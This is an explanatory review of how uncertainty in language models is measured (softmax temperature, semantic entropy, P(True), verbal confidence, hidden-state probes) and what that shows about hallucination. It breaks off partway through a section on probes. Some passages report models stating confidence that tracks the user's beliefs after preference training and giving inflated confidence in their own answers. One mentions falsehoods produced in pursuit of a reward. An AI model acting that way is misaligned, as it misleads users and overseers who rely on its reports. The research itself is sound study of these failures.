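# Using model uncertainty signals to explain hallucination and other odd model behaviour: what the evidence so far supports

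## What does it mean for a language model to be uncertain, and what would count as an explanation?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Each prediction assigns probabilities to possible continuations, sometimes spread across hundreds of them and sometimes concentrated almost entirely on one. The width of that spread is the model's uncertainty, and an uncertainty signal is any number that researchers compute from a model's outputs or internal states to measure it. Researchers study these signals mostly because of hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the material the model is working from. A signal that rises when an answer is wrong can be used to warn readers. It is a separate question whether the signal can also show why the answer went wrong, or help explain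 other odd behaviour, such as a model repeating one sentence endlessly or dropping a correct answer as soon as a user objects.

### From a prompt to an answer

A model begins by cutting the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it and receives an update, which the layer adds to what was already there. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state. At the top of the stack the model converts the last token's hidden state into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the raw score of token $i$ and $\tau$ for a setting called the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

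$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing among only three tokens, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that temperature never changes the order of the candidates. But it changes the spread of their probabilities a great deal, so the spread partly reflects a setting chosen by whoever runs the model.

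These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. To generate text, the software either takes the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It then appends the token to the text so far and runs the model again. Sampling is why the same question can get different answers on different tries. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

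A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs produces a single distribution over two labels, so its uncertainty is easy to define. A language model produces a new distribution at every token, and the set of answers it could give is unbounded. For this reason, according to Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, the older methods do not carry over directly. A language model's uncertainty can also be measured in several places, which may give different results. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions put to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. On a maths problem, the sampled answers all agreed but were wrong, while the hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On a question of opinion, the token probabilities were spread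 over many phrasings, although the answers all took the same stance.

Researchers have two basic tools for working with hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off them. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use one to estimate the probability that a token belongs to an invented name, date or citation:

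$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the token's hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs, instead of only reading them, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Hallucination and confabulation

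Kang and colleagues define hallucination to include both factual errors and departures from the prompt or supplied context. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would limit the term to confident errors, which excludes a wrong answer offered as a guess. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, agree, and they audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought the two tasks should be kept separate, but only 4 said their own work had done so. The broader definition is safer for asking what uncertainty explains, because making confidence part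 of the definition of hallucination partly settles how the two are related before anyone has measured it.

Confabulation is a narrower term than hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that their content changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In the paper's example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the molecular target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D, which is not. The paper distinguishes confabulations from misconceptions learned from bad training data, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, which look similar but have different causes.

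Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense. They put a question to a model in many paraphrases, under several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original mistake a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. By this definition, the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion, and a popular misconception that survives every rewording is a confabulation, though Farquhar and colleagues expressly exclude such misconceptions. A model that invents a new function for an obscure protein on each try, and never gives the real one, confabulates under both definitions. Farquhar and colleagues' definition is the useful one here because it depends on whether the content of the answer varies arbitrarily when the question is repeated, which can be measured without an answer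 key.

### Uncertainty and confidence

Liang and colleagues distinguish being uncertain from being not confident, which many papers treat as the same thing. Uncertainty is how widely the model's predictions are spread, and it can be measured without knowing the right answer. Confidence is an estimate that one particular answer is correct, so it can be checked against the truth. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) writes uncertainty as $U(x)$, a function of the question alone, and confidence as $C(x, y)$, a function of the question and a given answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example "What is the capital of France", where uncertainty depends on the probabilities of all the possible answers, including Paris, Lyon and Toulouse, while confidence in "Paris" depends on the probability of Paris.

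Uncertainty and confidence can vary independently. A model might give its most likely answer a probability of 0.5. If a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 1 bit. If fifty alternatives have 0.01 each, the entropy rises to about 3.8 bits, but confidence in the most likely answer is the same. Conversely, a model sampled twice on one question may return its most likely answer and then an unlikely one, in which case the confidence differs but the uncertainty does not. *Generating with Confidence* found that confidence was a more reliable guide than uncertainty to whether a given response was correct.

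Neither quantity measures whether an answer is true. The prompt "Name a river in France" has many correct answers, so it should produce a wide spread even when the model makes no error. A model that learned a misconception in training can give a false answer with a narrow spread.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual success rate, so that 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

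For example, a model might give three right answers with confidences of 99%, 98% and 95%, and three wrong answers with confidences of 97%, 93% and 90%. If uncertainty is 100 minus the confidence, the right answers score 1, 2 and 5 and the wrong ones score 3, 7 and 10. AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one wrong and one right answer, in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score. There are nine such pairs here. The wrong answers scoring 7 and 10 score higher than all three right answers, which makes six pairs in the correct order. The wrong answer scoring 3 scores higher than two of the right answers, which makes two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

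These confidences rank the answers well but are far too high as probabilities, averaging about 95% when half the answers are wrong. Subtracting 45 points from each would bring the average down to the true success rate but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the answers would stay in the same order. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers.

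Confidence scores can also be perfectly calibrated but fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues describe a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer.

Researchers disagree about whether to focus on discrimination, which AUROC measures, or calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale. Lamb and colleagues say the field has neglected calibration. Discrimination has to come first when explaining errors, because a score that is the same for every answer cannot explain why some are wrong and others are right. But a signal with a decent AUROC can still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a signal with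 an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also removed 52% of the correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%.

### Four claims a signal might support

Researchers' claims about uncertainty signals vary widely in strength. The weakest is that a signal predicts errors. The stronger claims, in increasing order, are that it shows where the errors are in the text, that it identifies their source, and that it is part of their cause.

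To show that a signal predicts errors, researchers need to test it on questions they didn't use to build or tune it, preferably from a different dataset. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy (the spread of sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning) with a classifier trained on hidden states. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 and the classifier 0.69, and the classifier did worse when its training questions came from other datasets. Researchers also need to define "wrong" before the test. Liang and colleagues complain that some papers require an exact match with the reference answer while others accept the same meaning, and that researchers then compare the results as if they measured the same thing.

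A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which sentence is false, so locating errors requires labels on individual tokens. Obeso and colleagues had a model with web search check the names, dates and citations in long answers and mark the unsupported ones. On Llama-3.3-70B, their linear probe detected these with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. But the labels contain errors, which limits what these figures can establish. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and when the researchers planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught about 81% of them and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged items. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also takes its token labels from strong models such as GPT-5, so its detector's score partly measures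 agreement with another model.

A signal can identify the source of an error only if it responds differently to different causes of uncertainty. "Who won the championship in 2024?" is hard to answer because it does not specify a sport, whereas a precise question about an obscure fact is hard because the model may never have learned it. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses this contrast to criticise scores that do not distinguish the two. Researchers can test a signal by checking whether it separates questions that are known to be hard for different reasons. A score that rises equally on both kinds of question may predict errors very well and still be useless for diagnosing them.

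Causation is the hardest claim to establish, because a signal can pass all the tests described so far without influencing the model's behaviour. For example, an unfamiliar topic might both widen the spread of a language model's predictions and produce a false answer, without the wider spread causing the false answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's scheme to sort the evidence. Observing that two things occur together supports a claim of association, but showing that changing one changes the other requires an intervention. They find that interpretability papers often describe evidence of association in causal language.

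This mistake is easy to make when a probe is accurate. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information present in hidden states, and warn that care is still needed in drawing conclusions from its presence alone. Joshi and colleagues cite a case where a probe was highly accurate, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

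The test for a causal claim is to alter the signal inside the model and observe what happens. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines such a claim about confidence. A positive result shows an effect only on the prompts tested, and other mechanisms may produce the same behaviour elsewhere. Explaining why a model gave one particular false answer requires knowing what it would have written had its internal state been different. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. It is easy to rerun the prompt with an edited hidden state, but much harder to know that the edit changed only the model's doubt.

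It also matters which behaviour changes. If turning up an uncertainty signal makes a model say "I don't know" more often, that is evidence that the signal affects whether the model answers. This result doesn't show where the false content comes from when the model does answer, and the signal could have this effect even if it poorly predicted whether the model's answers were correct.

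## How is uncertainty measured from what a model writes?

The uncertainty signals that need the least extra computation are numbers a model already computes to write its answer. If the reply to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter is the model's confidence in the whole answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their success rates, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. But the result depended on the format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration (how closely probabilities match success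 rates), and the largest model chose that option too rarely even after seeing worked examples.

Reading these probabilities takes no extra computation but requires access to them. Anyone who runs an open model can read the full distribution, whereas a commercial service may return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or none at all.

### From one token to a whole answer

Most answers are longer than one token. The obvious extension is the log-likelihood, which adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities and so equals the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. But every added token makes an answer less probable, so a full sentence looks more doubtful than a single word with the same meaning. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens $T$, which gives the mean negative log-likelihood:

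$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Some papers instead report perplexity, $e^{\text{NLL}}$. Others report $e^{-\text{NLL}}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as an average confidence per token.

Averaging token probabilities can make a doubtful answer look almost certain. Suppose a ten-token answer contains a name to which the model gave a probability of 0.3, while the other nine tokens are grammatical filler with probabilities of almost 1. The whole answer has a probability of about 0.3, but the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.89. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reduces this problem by weighting each token's log-probability by how much the token bears on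 the answer. The weights come from a separate encoder, a model that turns text into vectors.

Token entropy uses the probabilities of all the candidates at a given position, including those that the model did not choose:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \ln p_t(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The three-token example from the previous section, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, has an entropy of 0.83 nats at a temperature of 1. Its entropy is 0.44 nats at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.02 nats at a temperature of 2, close to the maximum of $\ln 3 = 1.10$. Entropies from different papers are therefore comparable only if the temperatures match.

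An answer has as many entropies as it has tokens, and their mean can hide one doubtful name just as the mean log-likelihood does. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean $\bar h$ with the maximum $h_{\max}$. They first collect token entropies from answers that a judge has passed as free of hallucination, and define $F_0(z)$ as the share of those tokens with an entropy of $z$ or less. The score for a new answer is

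$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\, F_0(h_{\max})}$$

If an answer's mean entropy is higher than the entropy of 60% of the reference tokens and its maximum is higher than that of 99% of them, the score is about 0.77. Computing the score takes one run of the model, and in the paper's tests it performed about as well as methods that sample several answers. The mathematical guarantees assume that the entropies within an answer are independent draws from one distribution, which, according to the paper, is not strictly true.

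None of these measures separates doubt about facts from doubt about wording. A model asked for the capital of France might be about equally likely to open with "It's" or "The capital", so the entropy at the first token is high even if both openings always lead to "Paris".

### Comparing several answers

One way around the wording problem is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This is usually called self-consistency. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any chatbot, but every extra sample takes more computation. Software can compare the final numbers in maths problems directly, but for ordinary sentences it needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same.

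Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and used a second language model to reduce the wordier ones to a short standard form. They define semantic confidence as the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning, so if 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", semantic confidence is 0.7. Like any measure of confidence in a single answer, it doesn't reflect how the remaining answers are divided.

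### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, uses several sampled answers to one question and takes into account every group of answers that share a meaning. They sampled ten answers per question in their experiments but consider about five enough.

The next step groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. As replies to a question about the capital of France, "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" entail each other, so they go into the same group. "Paris" entails "a city on the Seine", but "a city on the Seine" doesn't entail "Paris", so those two go into different groups. The test can use a natural language inference model, which is a classifier trained to recognise entailment, or a general-purpose language model. Each new answer joins an existing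 group if it matches one and otherwise starts a new group.

The last step computes the entropy over the groups $C_1, \dots, C_K$:

$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(C_k) \ln P(C_k)$$

There are two standard ways to estimate $P(C_k)$. The discrete version uses the group's share of the sampled answers, so it doesn't need token probabilities. The other version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, usually after correcting for length, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Suppose three sampled answers have length-corrected probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first two mean the same. Counting gives the two groups probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, with an entropy of 0.64 nats. Weighting by probability gives them 0.875 and 0.125, with an entropy of 0.38 nats.

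Grouping can change the picture a great deal. Take ten answers, all worded differently. If software treats each string as a separate outcome with a probability of 0.1, the entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, the highest value possible for ten samples. Now suppose that the ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.90$$

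The other 1.40 nats came from different wordings of the same answer.

If all ten answers have the same meaning, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong. Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the effect on TruthfulQA, where models tend to repeat popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, with an AUROC of only 0.58.

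The score also depends on the test for shared meaning. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, point out that merging answers with different meanings makes uncertainty look too low, while splitting paraphrases makes it look too high. In the example with ten answers, wrongly splitting the group of 6 into two groups of 3 raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.31. Wrongly merging the groups of 6 and 3 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.33.

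Methods that compare answers by meaning sometimes separate answers that agree and merge answers that differ. Farquhar and colleagues found that their method separated answers giving a full date from answers giving only the year, and so treated the model as uncertain. On a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, it merged "brain" with "central nervous system", although only "brain" is correct. Hoche and colleagues tested the comparison step on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. When two correct answers differed greatly in length, entailment classifiers gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose sentence encoders made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other because a fact had been changed.

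### The original experiment and cheaper versions

In their main test, published in *Nature* in 2024, Farquhar and colleagues gave models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families questions on trivia, biomedicine, web searches, reading comprehension and arithmetic word problems. They computed the entropy from answers sampled at a temperature of 1. They also generated a separate answer at a temperature of 0.1, and a language model marked that answer as right or wrong.

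In this experiment, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Rubinlake's technology assessment, *LLM Evaluation Using Semantic Entropy*, lists the averages for the simpler alternatives as 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. The gap of about 0.10 between the two entropy measures is the best evidence that grouping matters, since both start from sampled answers. For longer texts, the researchers extracted individual claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and measured semantic entropy on those questions. The models are now several generations old, so the experiment is more useful as a reference point than as a guide to how well the method works today.

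Farquhar and colleagues estimate that sampling and comparing the answers takes roughly ten times as much computation in total as generating a plain answer. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 90 runs of the entailment classifier, although comparing new answers only with existing groups avoids many of these runs.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces the number of samples needed to estimate entropy over meanings. The method keeps a running estimate of how probable each meaning is, updates it after every sample, and stops once the entropy estimate is precise enough. Hard questions therefore get more samples than easy ones. The method also uses the fact that a meaning must be at least as probable as any one sentence that expresses it. If the model gives the string "Paris" a probability of 0.95, all other meanings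 together have a probability of at most 0.05, so a single sample is enough to show that the entropy is low.

On average, Ciosek and colleagues' method needed 59% as many samples as the original method to detect hallucinations equally well. Its advantage is largest with few samples. On trivia questions put to Llama-2-7B-chat, it had an AUROC of 0.74 with two samples per question, compared with 0.67 for simple counting. With five samples, the AUROCs were 0.76 and 0.73.

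Hoche and colleagues reduce the computation needed to compare answers. Their encoder processes each answer once, together with the question, and turns it into a vector, so ten answers take ten runs. They trained it on sampled answers that a language model had marked as right or wrong, reasoning that two right answers to the same question must agree and that a right and a wrong answer must differ. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, their best version averaged an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. However, the training pairs never included two wrong answers, and whether wrong answers agree with each other matters a good deal for detecting hallucinations. The higher scores suggest, but only indirectly, that the encoder handles such pairs well.

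Raveendran and colleagues also replace the entailment test with vectors, and group the answers by the distance between their vectors. Each group has an actual answer at its centre, so a person can check what the group contains. Their scores were competitive with the original method's on older models of about 7 billion parameters. But they chose the grouping thresholds separately for each model and dataset to get the best AUROC, which requires answers already marked right or wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from a model's hidden states.

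### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being true. After the model answers a question, the software places the question and answer in a new prompt, with an instruction to label the proposed answer (A) True or (B) False, and records the probability of (A). This takes one short extra run and access to the probabilities of the option letters, but no comparison between answers.

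Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues got better results by showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. In their example, five attempts to name the third president of the United States include Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each, so the prompt contains evidence about which answer the model gives most often. The gain was smaller for tasks that require long answers, such as writing code. This version also loses much of the savings in computation because it needs several samples.

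Models may find it harder to judge their own answers than someone else's. Kadavath and colleagues suggest this could be because a model's own samples lie close to the boundary between what it would accept and reject, or because the model is overconfident about them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence for overconfidence: instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. P(True) also works much better on some models than on others. In Ciosek and colleagues' tests, its AUROC on Llama-2-7B-chat was between 0.44 and 0.47, so wrong answers tended to get slightly higher scores than right ones. On the larger Mistral-Small-24B, it was between 0.65 and 0.84.

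Verbal confidence requires the least access to the model, because the user just asks how sure it is and reads the reply. This takes only a few extra tokens. Kadavath and colleagues tried an early form of it, training models to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage in steps of ten. They saw no major gains in early experiments and switched to a numerical output added to the model.

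Models often use too few different values when stating their confidence. Suppose a model states 95% for every right answer and for four out of five wrong ones, and 80% for the remaining wrong answers. A fifth of the wrong answers rank below the right ones, and the rest are tied with them. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is only 0.6. Rescaling the percentages can't fix this, because answers with the same stated confidence would still be tied.

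Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence while making it worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, as measured by AUROC. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found this pattern in reasoning models as they went through several kinds of reinforcement learning. The models kept to a narrow set of confidence values, which left the training little variety to reward. Supervised training before reinforcement learning roughly doubled the number of distinct values and improved both calibration and AUROC.

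Calibration also doesn't show whether a model's stated confidence is faithful, meaning that it matches the uncertainty in the model's own behaviour. If a model's stated confidence is 90% but it gives the same answer in only five of ten samples, the statement is unfaithful, whatever the right answer is. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, training on human preferences can cause this mismatch by making a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user's beliefs. The stated confidence then partly measures agreement with the user. Researchers therefore have to check stated confidence against another signal before using it to explain an error.

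### How post-training changes the readings

All these measures depend on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by training on human preferences or reinforcement learning.

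Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why base models should be well calibrated. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for a certain type of question but is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from that meaning would improve its predictions of the training text. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would help. They also assume that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This kind of adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will be distributed over meanings.

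The theory implies that base models should be well calibrated when they give short, direct answers, and that calibration may fail after reinforcement learning or when a model reasons at length before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Base models that reasoned step by step on school maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled answers differed from it.

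Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied high-confidence errors, which matter most for detection. They put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and counted wrong answers with a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95. The base models each made 38 to 104 such errors and the instruction-tuned versions 560 to 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase. Accuracy also fell by about 8 to 11 percentage points, far too little to account for the rise.

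Part of the increase in confident errors came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models the same plain prompts as their base versions, the tuned models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often. The exact multiples are unreliable because the paper's counts differ. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in the main comparison and 10-fold in the comparison of prompts. But confident errors increased in every model.

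Huang and colleagues attribute much of the overconfidence to the mathematics of DPO. Let $\Delta$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss for a pair, which training tries to reduce, and its slope are

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \Delta)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The slope is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so widening the gap always reduces the loss, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify preferring one answer.

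To test this, they capped the gap, setting the cap lower where the original model was more uncertain. After eight passes through the preference data, Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors with standard DPO and 1,559 with the cap, or 35% fewer. This is better evidence than a correlation, because only the training objective differed. But after a single pass, the cap reduced confident errors by just 2%, from 1,630 to 1,591. Unlimited widening of the gap therefore seems to explain the damage from prolonged preference training better than it explains the overconfidence that was already there.

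Other comparisons suggest that the type of post-training matters. *Know When You're Wrong* trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already undergone reinforcement learning, in several ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the calibration error to 0.034 and gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 after further reinforcement learning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left models overconfident. Before this training, the models gave their final decision a probability close to 1 in almost every sampled response, whether the decision was right or wrong. Rewarding correct responses could not teach the models to express doubt in their final decisions, because there were hardly any doubtful responses to reward.

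Supervised fine-tuning does not reliably improve every signal, though. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how much answer quality improves when a system discards its least confident answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random. Fine-tuning raised the score for average token probability from 0.06 to 0.35 on a reading-comprehension dataset, but the score stayed close to zero on school maths problems. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long reasoning traces from a stronger model. The fine-tuned model's confidence, measured before it began its own trace, had an average AUROC of 0.53 on four sets of competition maths problems, barely better than guessing. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' account, since a model that needs a long calculation to reach its answer has little basis for predicting it beforehand.

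Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. However, changing the temperature cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one if the model's raw scores look the same for both.

Repeated sampling has the same problem. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers for each confident error from the instruction-tuned models, the models repeated the same false name all ten times for 68% of the errors. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Ciosek and colleagues' results, in which simple counting over five samples gave AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.87 on three instruction-tuned models. The most likely reason is that the studies included different errors. Huang and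 colleagues' figure comes from an analysis of answers given with very high confidence, where there is little variation to measure, while Ciosek and colleagues included errors of every kind.

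## How is uncertainty read from a model's internal states?

When a model gives the same false answer with high confidence in every sample, samples and token probabilities can't distinguish the error from a fact the model knows well. But the internal states it computes before producing those probabilities might still differ between the two cases. Researchers study these states in open models because reading them requires access to the model's internals.

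### Four places to look

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Each of these components adds a vector to the hidden state. Liang and colleagues identify four places where researchers can observe uncertainty: the vectors that individual components add, the hidden state they add up to, the distribution over next tokens, and the distribution over meanings used to compute semantic entropy.

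In principle, each of these determines the next, but every step discards information. Two large updates that cancel out leave the same hidden state as two updates of zero. The model also rescales the final hidden state to a standard size before turning it into token scores, so two hidden states that differ only in length give identical probabilities. Grouping answers by meaning removes differences in wording. Signs of a likely error could therefore be lost before the output. The internal states contain at least as much information as the output, but the useful part may be hard for a classifier to find among thousands of numbers.

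Liang and colleagues tested how much the inner observations help to predict wrong answers, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They began with features based on the meanings of a model's main answer and 20 further samples, and trained a small classifier to predict whether the main answer was correct. Then they added features of the token distributions, then of the hidden states, and finally of the component updates, training a new classifier each time. These are the AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Qwen model on two sets of open factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU:

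| Features given to the classifier | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Adding token distributions | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Adding hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Adding component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Across all three models and datasets, the AUROC fell at only 3 of 27 steps, and by no more than 0.005. The extra features probably made training harder at those steps, since each classifier had all the information the previous one had. The total gain was also small, at most 0.039. Because the feature sets are cumulative, the figures measure what internal states add to 21 written answers, not how well internal states would do alone.

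Hidden states helped most in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, adding 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA, compared with 0.004 and 0.006 in the base version. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is distributed in the hidden state. They also found that hidden states helped most with confident errors, which are the hardest to detect from the output. This is some evidence that post-training can make a model's output less informative about its errors without removing that information from inside the model. But hidden states added only 0.005 and 0.008 in the instruction-tuned Llama model, so the effect may vary a lot between models.

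### Training a probe to predict correctness

Researchers usually read hidden states with a linear probe. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a widely used kind, P(IK) ("probability that I know"), which estimates, before a model starts to answer a question, how likely it is to answer correctly. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes of this kind on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

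They first sampled 32 answers to each question and counted an answer as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers. They then saved the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the prompt, and trained the probe to predict the share of correct answers from it. If that share is $q$ and the probe's output is $p$, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$L = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

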